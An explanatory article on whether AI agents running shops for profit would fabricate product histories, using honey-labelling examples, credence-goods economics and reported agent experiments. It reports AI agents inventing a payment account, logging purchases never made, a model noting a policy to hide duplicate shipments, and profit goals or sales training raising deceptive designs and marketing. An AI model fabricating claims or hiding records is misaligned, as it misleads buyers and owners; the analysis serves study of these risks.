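# Detecting fabricated provenance produced by profit-seeking AI agents in commerce

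## Provenance, credence goods and AI agents that sell

Provenance is the history of a good: who made it, where and when, from what materials, and who has owned it since. Art dealers use the word for a painting's chain of past owners, but sellers make similar claims about olive oil, timber, diamonds and eggs. Buyers pay for these histories and usually cannot check them, so a seller can invent one and charge more. Forgers and relabellers have done this for centuries. Since 2025, a few companies have put AI systems in charge of whole shops, told them to make a profit, and let them choose the stock, set the prices and answer customers. Would such a system invent a history for what it sells, and would checks designed to catch human cheats detect it?

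### Why the history of a good changes its price

Suppose a jar of honey sells for $8 without a label and $20 with a label that names one valley as its source. A shopper comparing the two jars would see no difference in the honey and might well taste none.

The extra $12 buys information about the past, and people have good reasons to want it. Some use origin to judge things they cannot observe, such as whether the producer diluted the honey with syrup. Others care which beekeepers get the money. Someone buying a present may want one with a story. Buyers of expensive objects also have legal and financial reasons. A court can order stolen art returned to its former owner, and anyone who hopes to resell a painting needs a history that the next buyer will accept.

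Still, the whole $12 premium depends on a few printed words. A seller who puts the valley's name on an $8 jar collects the premium for the cost of a label, and the customer still gets good honey.

### What a buyer can find out, and when

Economists classify the qualities of a good by when the buyer learns about them. In a 1970 article on information and consumer behaviour, Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience qualities, which show only in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities. These matter to the buyer, but normal use never reveals them, so the buyer must pay for more information to assess them. Their example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the organ is diseased. A patient who feels fine afterwards has to take the surgeon's word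 that it was.

The honey has all three kinds of quality. Its colour and weight are search qualities. Its taste is an experience quality, which the buyer can judge from one spoonful. Durability is also an experience quality, but it takes longer to judge. The buyer of a folding chess set learns whether the hinges hold after a few years. The honey's origin is a credence quality, because the buyer cannot tell which valley it came from even after eating the whole jar. A credence good is a good with a quality that the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

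Regular customers stop returning to a shop whose honey tastes unpleasant, but they keep buying pleasant honey that comes from a different valley than the shop claims.

Origin can be verified, though at a cost. A laboratory can analyze the pollen in the jar, and anybody can drive to the valley and count the hives. No shopper will do either for a $12 purchase, but plenty of buyers would pay for the equivalent on a $20 million painting. Whether origin works as a credence quality therefore depends partly on how much money is at stake. Cheap goods with a modest premium are in the worst position, because the premium is big enough to tempt a cheat but too small to cover the cost of an investigation.

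### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

False labels harm the buyers they mislead. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that they can also harm honest sellers and even end trade altogether. His argument uses the market for second-hand cars, where "lemons" are bad cars.

Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so a car of quality 1 is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer. With full information, every car should be sold, because some price always leaves both sides better off.

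If only the owners know the quality, buyers cannot tell one car from another, so all cars must sell at a single price. At a price of 2, every owner is willing to sell, but the average car on offer has quality 1 and is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At 1.5, owners of anything better than 1.5 keep their cars, the average quality on offer drops to 0.75, and a buyer values that at about 1.13. Lowering the price again only drives out the next-best cars. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price above zero. The market disappears, and the gain from trade, which would have averaged half a unit per car, is lost.

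The total collapse depends on how much more buyers value the cars than their owners do. If buyers valued them at more than twice what the owners did, every car would sell even with the quality hidden. The collapse also depends on sellers knowing more than buyers. In Akerlof's model, trade survives if both are equally unsure about each car. The mechanism is general, and Akerlof applied it to fraud, arguing that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market." On that view, the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated customers lose and the legitimate business that never takes place.

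The honey market works the same way. Suppose an honest beekeeper can supply a jar of real valley honey for $14. Shoppers who believe every label will pay $20, which is $12 more than they would pay for plain honey. If they think a quarter of the labels are false, they will pay only $17, because they have a three-in-four chance of getting the honey worth the extra $12. If they think half are false, the price falls to $14 and the beekeeper only breaks even. Past that point the honest producers leave, the share of false labels rises further, and the price falls back to $8. Shoppers can then buy plain honey but not valley honey, even though some would gladly pay $20 for it and somebody could supply it for $14. A different supply cost would move the threshold, but there is one whenever valley honey costs more to supply than plain honey sells for.

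But the calculation assumes that shoppers have some idea how many labels are false. Shoppers' opinion of used cars stays roughly in line with the facts because people who buy bad cars find out and talk about it. People who buy mislabelled honey never find out, so a steady price for a credence good like honey is poor evidence that the labels are true. Shoppers may go on paying $20 for years, while the relabellers take their $12 and the honest beekeepers notice only stiff competition, until a journalist or an inspector publishes an estimate of how many labels are false and the price drops at once.

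Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, and licences or diplomas. Brand names work because disappointed customers can retaliate by no longer buying the brand. But customers who can't detect a false origin won't be disappointed by it, so neither brand names nor money-back guarantees protect them. Licensing gives the job of checking to someone with the time and skill for it, which helps if that person is honest and actually checks. Economists have since worked out formally when liability or verification keeps sellers of credence goods honest. Buyers can deal with some other frauds themselves. In one of Akerlof's examples, traders in Indian bazaars mixed stones of the same colour and shape as the grains into rice, and housewives had to pick them out by hand.

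### Shops run by AI agents

An AI seller's agent is a system that writes listings, sets prices, deals with suppliers or answers customers on a seller's behalf, with little supervision. The best-documented early example is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). For about a month, the AI company and Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI systems for safety, had a version of the language model Claude run a shop consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model was told that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits from it", and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, email wholesalers (Andon Labs played the wholesaler, but the model was not told this), keep notes, chat with customers and change prices. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder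 and how to reply to customers.

The agent lost money. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount even though, as one of them pointed out, they were nearly all of its customers. For a while it told people to send payment to an account it had made up. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too eager to please. The same weakness turned up elsewhere: according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the firm's agents had yet made a meaningful profit.

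For a second phase, Anthropic added another agent as chief executive to put the shopkeeper under "more pressure to perform". It also used newer models and opened sites in New York and London. This time the business became profitable, The Decoder reported, and weeks of negative margins largely stopped.

Andon Labs then moved from the office to a street-front shop, Andon Market, a boutique that opened in San Francisco in spring 2026. It is run by an agent named Luna, also built on a Claude model. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs rented the premises for three years and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. It instructed the agent to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Human clerks greet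 visitors and fill the shelves. Customers with questions about an item pick up a telephone and ask the agent, as a reporter found for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*.

How much Luna does alone is disputed. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's thirteenth day, the agent reports making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders and website text, most of them without human input. This is Luna's own account, and although someone had asked for logs, the post gives only a few examples. Visitors quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) were less impressed. SFGate's reporter thought that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions, and a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Nobody disputes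 that Luna deals with the suppliers and talks to the customers, which are the parts of the job that matter for provenance.

Andon Market's website offers "Raw California honey", candles "made in LA", and vases and cups by a named potter in San Francisco, from $45. Nothing suggests that any of these claims is false, and shops commonly take such claims from their suppliers. But a shopper at the shelf cannot check where the honey came from, and asking the shopkeeper means asking Luna, the agent that chose the product and set its price. A human owner of a small shop also chooses the products and sets the prices, but has probably met the potter, can recall whether anyone ever mentioned California, and will be embarrassed in front of the neighbours if a claim turns out to be false. Luna has emails and notes, and such notes can be wrong. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg,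 2026) reports that another Andon Labs agent, overwhelmed with orders from *Fortune*'s staff, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them.

### How much selling AI agents do now

Businesses that an agent runs from end to end are still few and small. By September 2026 Luna's $100,000 was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to SFGate's account of a visit, quoted on Slashdot. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed revenue. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson had told Lichtenberg in June that humans could probably not do much better than the vending-machine agent. That may be true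 of vending machines, but Petersson conceded that shops and cafés are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators.

Other companies are also using agents to run businesses. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought three small online businesses and put a network of agents in charge, with a human owner who sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's is about 3% lower than at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the software behind its own shops, so that outsiders can hand a business over to agents with access to email, phone and banking. If many people take up the offer, the number of businesses run by agents, now small, will grow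 quickly.

Most of these ventures explicitly aim to make a profit, but the pressure to do so varies. A clerk at Andon Market told Axios that its backers will cover rent and operations for three years, so the AI can learn without having to make a profit. An agent with its rent covered has less to gain from a false label than a shopkeeper who is close to going out of business, so a clean record at Andon Market would be weak evidence about agents in general. Andon Labs' contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, is closer to real competition. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google devise their own businesses, open them on the web and try to make the most money from real customers. The fifteen businesses listed in early December 2026, including a translation service and a seller of same-day funeral programmes, had made twelve sales in total, and all were running at a loss.

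## What counts as fabricated provenance

Fabricated provenance is a claim about a good's history, or a document or review supporting such a claim, that a person or AI system made up without basing it on any record or observation. For example, a shopkeeper or AI agent that buys honey of unstated origin and prints a valley's name on the jar has fabricated the honey's provenance.

The definition doesn't require a fabricated history to be false. Most are false, because a seller who picks a honey's valley of origin at random will rarely pick the right one, but a few are true by luck. A seller can also invent a laboratory report for honey that really does come from the stated valley. The buyer gets the right honey, but the report is worthless as evidence because the seller could have written the same one for any jar.

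The definition also leaves out intent. That is more controversial, because most people think of fabrication as something a liar does on purpose.

### Claims that look similar

Sellers can mislead without making anything up. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts the misleading output of language models into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which a true statement misleads through framing or emphasis. Only fabrication falls under the definition used here. All 50 benchmarks surveyed in the paper test for fabrication, while nine test for omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion.

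Vague praise is also related to fabricated provenance but distinct from it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls such praise empty rhetoric, meaning flowery language that adds no substance. "Honey with the soul of the mountains" names no mountain or beekeeper, so it makes no checkable claim about the past. But a small change in wording can turn praise into such a claim. *AI网红翻车，到底谁在说“亲测有效”* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on virtual influencers, contrasts "It feels moisturising to me", an opinion about a skin cream, with "I wore it for a day and my skin really did get moister", which describes an event that either happened or did not.

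Hallucination is harder to classify. A language model writes by continuing patterns it learned in training, so if its records give no origin for a jar of honey, it may supply a plausible one, even without any aim. A hallucinated origin still counts as fabricated, because it comes from text about other people's honey and not from a record of this jar.

### Fakes and forgeries

In *When Imitation is Not Flattery*, an article for the Center for Art Law, Stein quotes an appraiser who defines a fake as a copy, a replica or a misattributed piece, and a forgery as a work made to mislead. A student's practice copy of a Vermeer harms nobody until somebody offers it as a Vermeer. A former US prosecutor whom Stein cites says that even copying an artist's signature is not in itself unlawful, as long as nobody makes a false claim about the result.

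The deception can therefore lie entirely in an item's claimed history. In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Irvin (2007) points out that a forger can take a work that somebody made innocently and falsify only its provenance. Irvin adopts Michael Wreen's definition, on which a forged XY is not a genuine XY but somebody represents it as one "with the intention to deceive". X is a source and Y is a kind of thing, as in a Vermeer painting or honey from a particular valley. The relabelled $8 jar fits this definition, since only its history is false.

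For some goods, history is part of what the thing is, so it matters even when the contents are identical. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called an art form autographic if even the most exact copy of a work does not count as genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* notes, for example, that only the canvas Raphael painted in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*. Honey sold by valley is similar, since a jar from the next valley would be the wrong honey even if it matched molecule for molecule.

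The art world's terms do not fit AI sellers neatly. An expert who studies a painting and names the wrong artist has produced a misattribution, which those terms class as a fake, but has not fabricated anything, because the attribution came from observation. Whether a machine-written history is a forgery depends on whether a machine can intend to deceive.

English law distinguishes false statements from false documents. *Forgery and Counterfeiting*, the CPS's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that a document containing a lie is not necessarily a forgery under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. It has to "tell a lie about itself". A letter in which a seller falsely claims that honey comes from a particular valley is not a forgery, because the seller did write it, but a letter on the notepaper of a beekeepers' association that never wrote it is. According to a law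 textbook's chapter on *Forgery and related offences*, country-of-origin markings on goods are not documents in this sense, so a false marking usually amounts to fraud. A false label and a forged letter are both fabricated provenance, but they need different checks. An inspector can ask the association whether it wrote the letter, but a label has no author to ask except the seller.

### Five honey listings

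Suppose an AI agent runs a honey shop, and honey from Alder Valley sells for a higher price. The agent might write any of these listings.

| Listing | What the agent has in its records | What the owner told it to do | What a buyer would believe | Fabricated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honey from Alder Valley" | An invoice for a blend of imported honey | Raise the profit on each jar | The bees live in Alder Valley | Yes |
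| "Gathered by the Moreno family, beekeepers in Alder Valley since 1962" | An invoice for "honey, 340 g", with no origin | Write a warm description | A real family keeps hives there | Yes |
| "Packed in Alder Valley" | An invoice for imported honey and a bill from a bottling plant in the valley | Mention the valley | The bees live in Alder Valley | No, but misleading |
| "Honey from Alder Valley" | A supplier's statement, which is false, that the honey comes from the valley | Copy the origin from the supplier's papers | The bees live in Alder Valley | By the supplier, not the agent |
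| "Honey from Alder Valley" | An invoice for a blend of imported honey | Write that the honey comes from the valley | The bees live in Alder Valley | Yes, on the owner's orders |

Three of the five listings are word for word the same. A shopper would believe the same thing after reading any of them and pay the same price, and neither a shopper nor software could tell them apart from the web page alone. They differ in their records and instructions, which buyers never see.

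No one had to be dishonest for the agent to invent the Moreno family. The owner asked for warmth and supplied no facts, so the agent made up details. If a Moreno family in Alder Valley turned out to have supplied the honey, the listing would be true but still fabricated, because the agent had no way of knowing. It could have asked the supplier or left the origin out.

"Packed in Alder Valley" is accurate, but most readers would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Shi and colleagues warn that statements of this kind get past simple fact-checking. People use the same technique. Stein describes a group of sharks in formaldehyde that Damien Hirst presented as works from the 1990s, although they dated from 2017. Hirst's company later explained that he had "conceived" them in the 1990s.

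An agent that repeats a lying supplier's claim has derived it from a record, so the fabrication happened further up the supply chain. The agent may still be careless. If real valley honey costs $14 a jar to supply and this supplier offers it for $5, a careful shopkeeper would ask how that is possible. An agent that doesn't ask is careless but hasn't fabricated anything. If it adds "gathered by hand at dawn" to the supplier's claim, it has fabricated those details.

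When the owner ordered the false label, the agent had an invoice that contradicted the order. Without the invoice, the agent would have had only the owner's word about the origin and would have been in the same position as with the lying supplier.

### Does it matter what the agent intended?

Some researchers include intent in their definitions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarizes the usual philosophical account, in which a liar makes a false statement without believing it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. That would exclude the Moreno family, since the agent had no view about where the honey came from. *AI Deception* (2025) separates hallucination from deception because whoever hallucinates gains nothing from the listener's response.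 This may work for a chatbot that gets a date wrong, but in a shop the seller collects the $12 premium whether the agent gave the false origin deliberately or by accident.

Can an AI system intend anything at all? Liang and colleagues argue that it makes sense to speak of a model's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritizes, and its "effective belief", meaning how it internally represents reality. They estimate the belief from the probability *p* that the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, and record its explicit claim *y* as 1 for true or 0 for false. Their Bullshit Index is then

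BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim. If a model asserts what it rates as likely, *r* is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. A consistent liar, which asserts what it rates as unlikely, has an *r* close to −1, and again an index close to 0. An index near 1 means that the claims have almost nothing to do with the beliefs. The index thus separates indifference to the truth from lying, and the sign of *r* separates lying from sincerity.

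One experiment tested shopping assistants built from small open models. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a user wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant's information confirmed the feature, ruled it out or left it blank. The experiment compared the models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. Before the training, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature in 20.9% of the blank cases and 11.8% of the cases where its information ruled the feature out. Afterwards, those rates were 84.5% and 67.9%. Its internal estimates changed much less than its claims, so it had not simply become confused about the products. These models are old and weak by current standards, so we can infer little about today's agents from these percentages. But the experiment shows that filling a gap and contradicting a record are measurably different, and that one kind of training can greatly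 increase both.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues against inferring intent from behaviour. A program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it will trade and deny it a quarter of the time. This looks like a cover-up, but nothing in the program favours the denial because of its effect on anybody. Similarly, an agent that picked valleys of origin at random from a list would sometimes pick an expensive one. Shkolnikov argues that even a model that does favour profitable falsehoods may be like a person reading from a script, since the strategy may come from its training or instructions. The researchers chose the reward for the shopping assistants, just as a shop's owner asks for the profit.

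Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't. This test requires no theory of machine minds. For example, falsely denying a trade protects the gains from it, while falsely confessing to one gains nothing, so a model that favours only the denial is responding to the advantage. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behaviour without this mechanism behind it, but also direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for misleading answers.

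In the honey case, we would count mistakes in both directions. A confused agent should sometimes label valley honey as plain, so one whose mistakes nearly all raise the price looks suspicious. This evidence is weaker than it seems because models learn from flattering product descriptions, which could bias their guesses upwards even without a profit motive. A better experiment would run the same agent with and without the instruction to make money.

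An inspector can detect a false claim on one jar without knowing the agent's intent, by checking whether a record or observation supports the claim. Intent becomes more useful over many listings, because guesses and calculated lies should leave different traces. An agent that guesses may name the Moreno family when first asked and the Rossi family the second time. An agent that responds to what buyers believe has a reason to keep its story consistent and to produce supporting documents, so it should be harder to catch.

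Blame depends much more on intent. Forgery in English law requires the forger to have intended that somebody accept the document as genuine and act on it to their own or another person's loss. The owner who ordered the false label intended that. The owner who asked for a warm description and never read the result was careless. Most people would think carelessness less bad, though it cost the customer just as much.

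The remedies differ too, as Shi and colleagues point out for language models in general. An agent that fills gaps can improve if its owner gives it the supplier's records and lets it leave the origin blank. That won't help with an agent that already had the invoice and wrote "Alder Valley" because that name is more profitable. In that case, the owner has to change what the agent is rewarded for or have someone else write the origin claims. The cause of a false claim is therefore worth investigating, but only after someone has found the claim. A definition that required intent would make inspectors settle the hardest question first, and would miss the Moreno family's case.

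### People who used AI to invent a history

People have already used AI to invent sellers and origins in bulk. In the cases below, humans chose the scheme and used AI to write the text and make the images. These cases show that the tools are good enough and that buyers will pay, but they don't show what an agent would do without being told to.

Many of the invented sellers are craftspeople about to close their businesses. *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026), an ABC News investigation, found dozens of such shops. One advertisement showed a man who had made flat caps by hand since 1973 and was closing his workshop the following Wednesday. Denny Svehla, a musician and small-business owner in Illinois, bought caps and added a tip to help the man clear out his workshop, and was then notified that the caps were shipping from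 mainland China. At least three sites, George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps, carried much the same story. When reporters asked a representative of George's Caps whether George existed, the representative did not answer and said instead that foreign-made goods are not automatically inferior.

The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* describes the same pattern in Britain. A business called C'est La Vie claimed that a couple named Eileen and Patrick had run it for 29 years in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter, but its returns address was in China. It later advertised a closing-down sale with 80% off, claiming that Patrick had died and Eileen was closing the business. After the BBC contacted it, the business briefly renamed itself "Alice and Fred".

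The BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'* reports that a real jeweller in Ontario who trades as C'est la vie gets regular calls from the Birmingham shop's angry customers. Another shop, Chester & Claire, claimed to have traded in London since 2005, but the BBC's *Meta accused of letting AI sellers 'run rampant'* traced it to the Netherlands. Its terms of service disclosed that AI might have created its stories, characters and boutique locations. The shop's history still counts as fabricated despite this disclosure, because it was not based on any record.

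One operator can pose as several invented people at once. *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, from the British consumer group Which?, describes an account that first showed a boy selling cardigans and later a man selling inflatables, each with a similar sad story. One website sold both products, and its reviewers' photographs appeared elsewhere online under other names.

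Some seed sellers also invent the plant. 404 Media's *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don't Exist* found AI-generated pictures of flowers shaped like birds and cat heads on eBay, Amazon and Etsy. The scam is older than image generators, but they have made it easier. Malwarebytes' *Scammers are using AI to sell impossible flowers* (2026) notes that sellers who once had to edit a photograph can now type a prompt, and found one packet for about $5.75. These seeds are not strictly a credence good, because buyers can eventually see what grows. But that can take months or years, and buyers whose seeds never sprout may well blame their own gardening, as FoodPrint's *When seeds online look too good to be true* observes.

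In China, sellers fake the place of production on live video. Legal Daily's *直播场景容不得弄虚作假* (2026), a newspaper commentary, describes hosts who use green screens and virtual backgrounds to appear in orchards and factories. One host, whose account was located in Shandong, offered blueberries fresh from the tree but shipped them from Guangzhou. Another sold sea bass as coming from Lianyungang when it came from Zhongshan, in a different province. Not all such inventions need AI. *主播编造“助农推荐官”身份营销，被市监罚款逾1万* (薛 and 陈, 2026) reports that regulators in Sichuan fined a host about 10,400 yuan for selling citrus fruit under an invented identity as a village's farm-aid representative, and mentions no AI.

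Courts and regulators have so far looked for the people responsible. In July 2026 a Shanghai court convicted three people of fraud over a looping AI-made livestream that sold cookers, according to 千龙网's *你在直播间里看到的带货场面，可能是AI合成的* (2026). An AI tool had written the sales pitch, but one of the three had picked the product and recruited the others. A regulator in Guangzhou fined the company behind a virtual character 68,288 yuan after the character told viewers that she had worn a pair of contact lenses all day and found them comfortable. The company lacked approval for a medical advertisement, 程 reports, and the regulator also reasoned that a virtual person has no experience of wearing lenses, so the company must have invented the effect. The same reasoning would apply to a virtual beekeeper who claims to remember the valley.

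Fabricating such memories costs little. 程's newspaper used a few photographs and a script to make a 15-second video of a virtual diner praising a restaurant. The video took about 12 minutes to make and cost less than 10 yuan, while agencies quoted around 1,500 yuan to send a real person.

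## Why a seller's agent under margin pressure may fabricate

An AI agent that runs a shop for profit may invent histories for its goods even if nobody asks it to. The argument for expecting this has five premises:

1. A better history sells a good faster or for more money.
2. Owners instruct agents to make a profit, or train or select them for it.
3. Inventing a history costs almost nothing.
4. Hardly anyone catches lies about credence qualities.
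5. Honesty training and honesty instructions don't reliably prevent lying.

If all five hold, some agents will fabricate, though the argument doesn't predict how many. The evidence on honesty training is the most mixed, because some recent models have traded honestly under pressure while others from the same companies have not.

### When a false label pays

For a seller that cares only about money, a false label pays when

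gain > chance of being caught × loss if caught.

Suppose an agent has 500 jars of plain honey. It can sell them honestly for $8 each, or print "Alder Valley" on the label and charge $20. The lie brings in an extra $12 a jar, or $6,000 in total. If someone exposes it, the shop has to refund every customer, which costs $10,000, and pay a $6,000 fine. With a 2% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 2% of $16,000, or $320, so the expected gain from the false label is $5,680. The label would become unprofitable if the chance of exposure rose above 37.5% or the loss exceeded $300,000, but a small honey shop is unlikely to face either.

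Margin pressure can raise the gain from lying. Suppose a shop buys plain honey for $5 a jar and sells it for $8, and buys real valley honey for $14 and sells it for $20. An honest jar of valley honey earns $6, and a jar of plain honey relabelled as valley honey earns $15, so a shop that could stock the real thing gains an extra $9 a jar by lying. If a bad harvest raises the cost of valley honey to $18 and selling prices stay the same, the honest jar earns only $2. The shop's best honest choice is then plain honey, which earns $3 a jar, so lying gains it an extra $12.

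Margin pressure can also reduce what a seller loses if it is caught. A shop that has $2,000 left after paying rent cannot pay a $16,000 penalty. It loses the $2,000 and any later earnings, which would be small if it was about to close anyway.

The condition describes a seller that calculates, but it also helps predict which false claims survive when an agent fills in a blank origin line out of habit. If an owner tries ten descriptions and keeps the one that sells best, an invented beekeeping family may stay on the label for years even though nobody intended to deceive.

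The agent's owner pays any fine for fabrication, so the fine affects the agent's choices only if the agent's instructions or training give weight to it. An agent scored on this month's profit may take risks that its owner would refuse.

### Better histories sell

Invented claims attract buyers, at least when the buyers are language models. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models act as shoppers and choose between two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. A shopper that ignored the extra features would have picked each listing about half the time. Llama-3.3-70B picked the dishonest listing essentially every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so at least 95% of the time. The least susceptible model, Gemma-3-27B, picked it 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature and 90%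 to 99% of the time when it contained several.

The result is less surprising than the percentages make it seem, because the instructions told the shoppers to judge value from the listed attributes and price, and gave them no way to check anything. A person in the same position might well choose the longer list too. The experiment also doesn't measure how much extra the shoppers would have paid. Many of the features in such listings are ordinary, such as waterproofing, and a customer can test them by using the product.

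The better evidence for invented histories is that people bought flat caps and jewellery from craftspeople who didn't exist. Those buyers were responding to a story about the seller.

Buyers may become more suspicious as false labels spread, which would reduce the premium and weaken the incentive to relabel, but not remove it. If shoppers think half of all valley labels are false, they will pay $14 for a labelled jar, and a relabeller still makes $6 more than by selling the same jar as plain honey.

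### Agents that work for profit

Owners of AI-run shops such as Project Vend and Andon Market have instructed their agents to make money. Does a commercial goal change what a model produces when nobody mentions deception?

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this with web design in *Deception at Scale*. They had four models write the code for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a product list, a shopping cart and a page for cancelling a membership. Some prompts included nine business rules, starting with "Maximize sales and revenue." Others included seven rules about serving the user, and the rest stated no goal. Each model made six attempts at every combination of component and goal condition, producing 1,080 components in total. Four designers then examined these for deceptive designs, meaning layouts or wording that push people into choices against their own interests.

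The designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the components. Each condition supplied a third of the components, which implies rates of about 52% with no stated goal, 68% with the business rules (15.8 percentage points higher) and 47% with the user rules (5.8 points lower). The profit motive made deceptive designs more common, but the models produced them about half the time without it, presumably because so many real shops use them.

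Chen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Krauß and colleagues in which 20 people used ChatGPT to make product or checkout pages, with the goal of making purchases or newsletter sign-ups more likely. Every page contained at least one deceptive design, and ChatGPT gave no warnings about them.

Most of these tricks don't involve fabrication. The most common kind uses colour to steer people or hides information they need. One generated product list came closer to fabrication. It showed two highly rated products without giving the number of reviews, and there were no reviews because the shop didn't exist. Such a rating is a harmless placeholder in a mock-up, but an owner who published the page unchanged would be presenting invented ratings as customers' opinions.

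Training, like instructions, can push a seller's agent toward deception. When researchers optimized language models to win customers in simulated markets, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The 14.0% is a relative increase, which would raise a rate of 10% to 11.4%, so most of the deception was present before the optimization.

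Owners can also select for profit by comparing models and choosing the one that earns the most. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes this comparison easy. Each model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and is scored on the money in the bank at the end. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and deals with customers who want refunds. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

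According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the firm had seen in its predecessors, but it also made far less money. Opus 4.7 had negotiated supplier prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers. An owner who chose between them by bank balance would pick Opus 4.7, which the firm had criticized for deceptive business practices.

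Most of that gap had causes other than honesty. Opus 4.8 left its machine half empty, charged too much for Coke and fell for scams. More recent results suggest that a good enough trader doesn't need to lie. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance on the benchmark, $15,515, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) states that Astra never lied. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that in the competitive version, GPT-5.6 Sol paid customers $655 in refunds and still won, while Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 across six runs.

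This is a real objection, but it may not apply to honey as it does to soft drinks. A vending machine's customers can see what they are buying, and in the Arena they almost always choose the cheapest option, so an appealing story about the crisps would earn nothing. An agent can do well there by keeping the machine full and bargaining hard. A honey seller that bargains just as hard still pays far more for valley honey than a relabeller pays for a blend, and customers can't tell the two honeys apart.

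### What an invented history costs

One more false sentence costs an agent too little to matter. An agent that is already writing a product description needs only a few more words to invent a valley the product came from or a family that made it. Andon Labs puts the model fees for running the vending business with GPT-6 Sol at $104 for a simulated year, including all the emails, price changes and notes.

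Finding out a product's true origin can easily take more effort than inventing one. To learn where a jar of honey came from, the agent has to email the supplier and wait, and the answer may be only "various countries".

Fake supporting evidence is somewhat harder to produce than a false claim. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition and consumer regulator has accused a man of supplying fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The alleged service used AI to write reviews, paid reviewers found through the messaging app Telegram, and offered businesses a dashboard for managing their ratings. A person ran the service, so the case doesn't show what an agent would do unprompted, but it suggests that writing the reviews was the easy part and that such an operation may still need real people to post them.

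A seller that invents a history also has to remember it, so that a customer who asks about the Moreno family in March and again in September gets matching answers. Current agents can be bad at this. Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes. An agent with notes like these could lose track of what it had invented.

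An agent that writes down a lie can remember it later, but the note is also evidence, which a human cheat would probably avoid creating. In the simulation, Grok 4.7, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, sometimes received the same shipment twice and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide the duplicates.

### Lies that the listener cannot check

A supplier in Vending-Bench can't see another supplier's invoices, so when a customer tells it what that supplier charges, it is in much the same position as a honey buyer. Like fabricated provenance, an invented quote is a claim about the past that affects a price and that the listener has to take on trust, but it concerns another supplier's price rather than the origin of a good.

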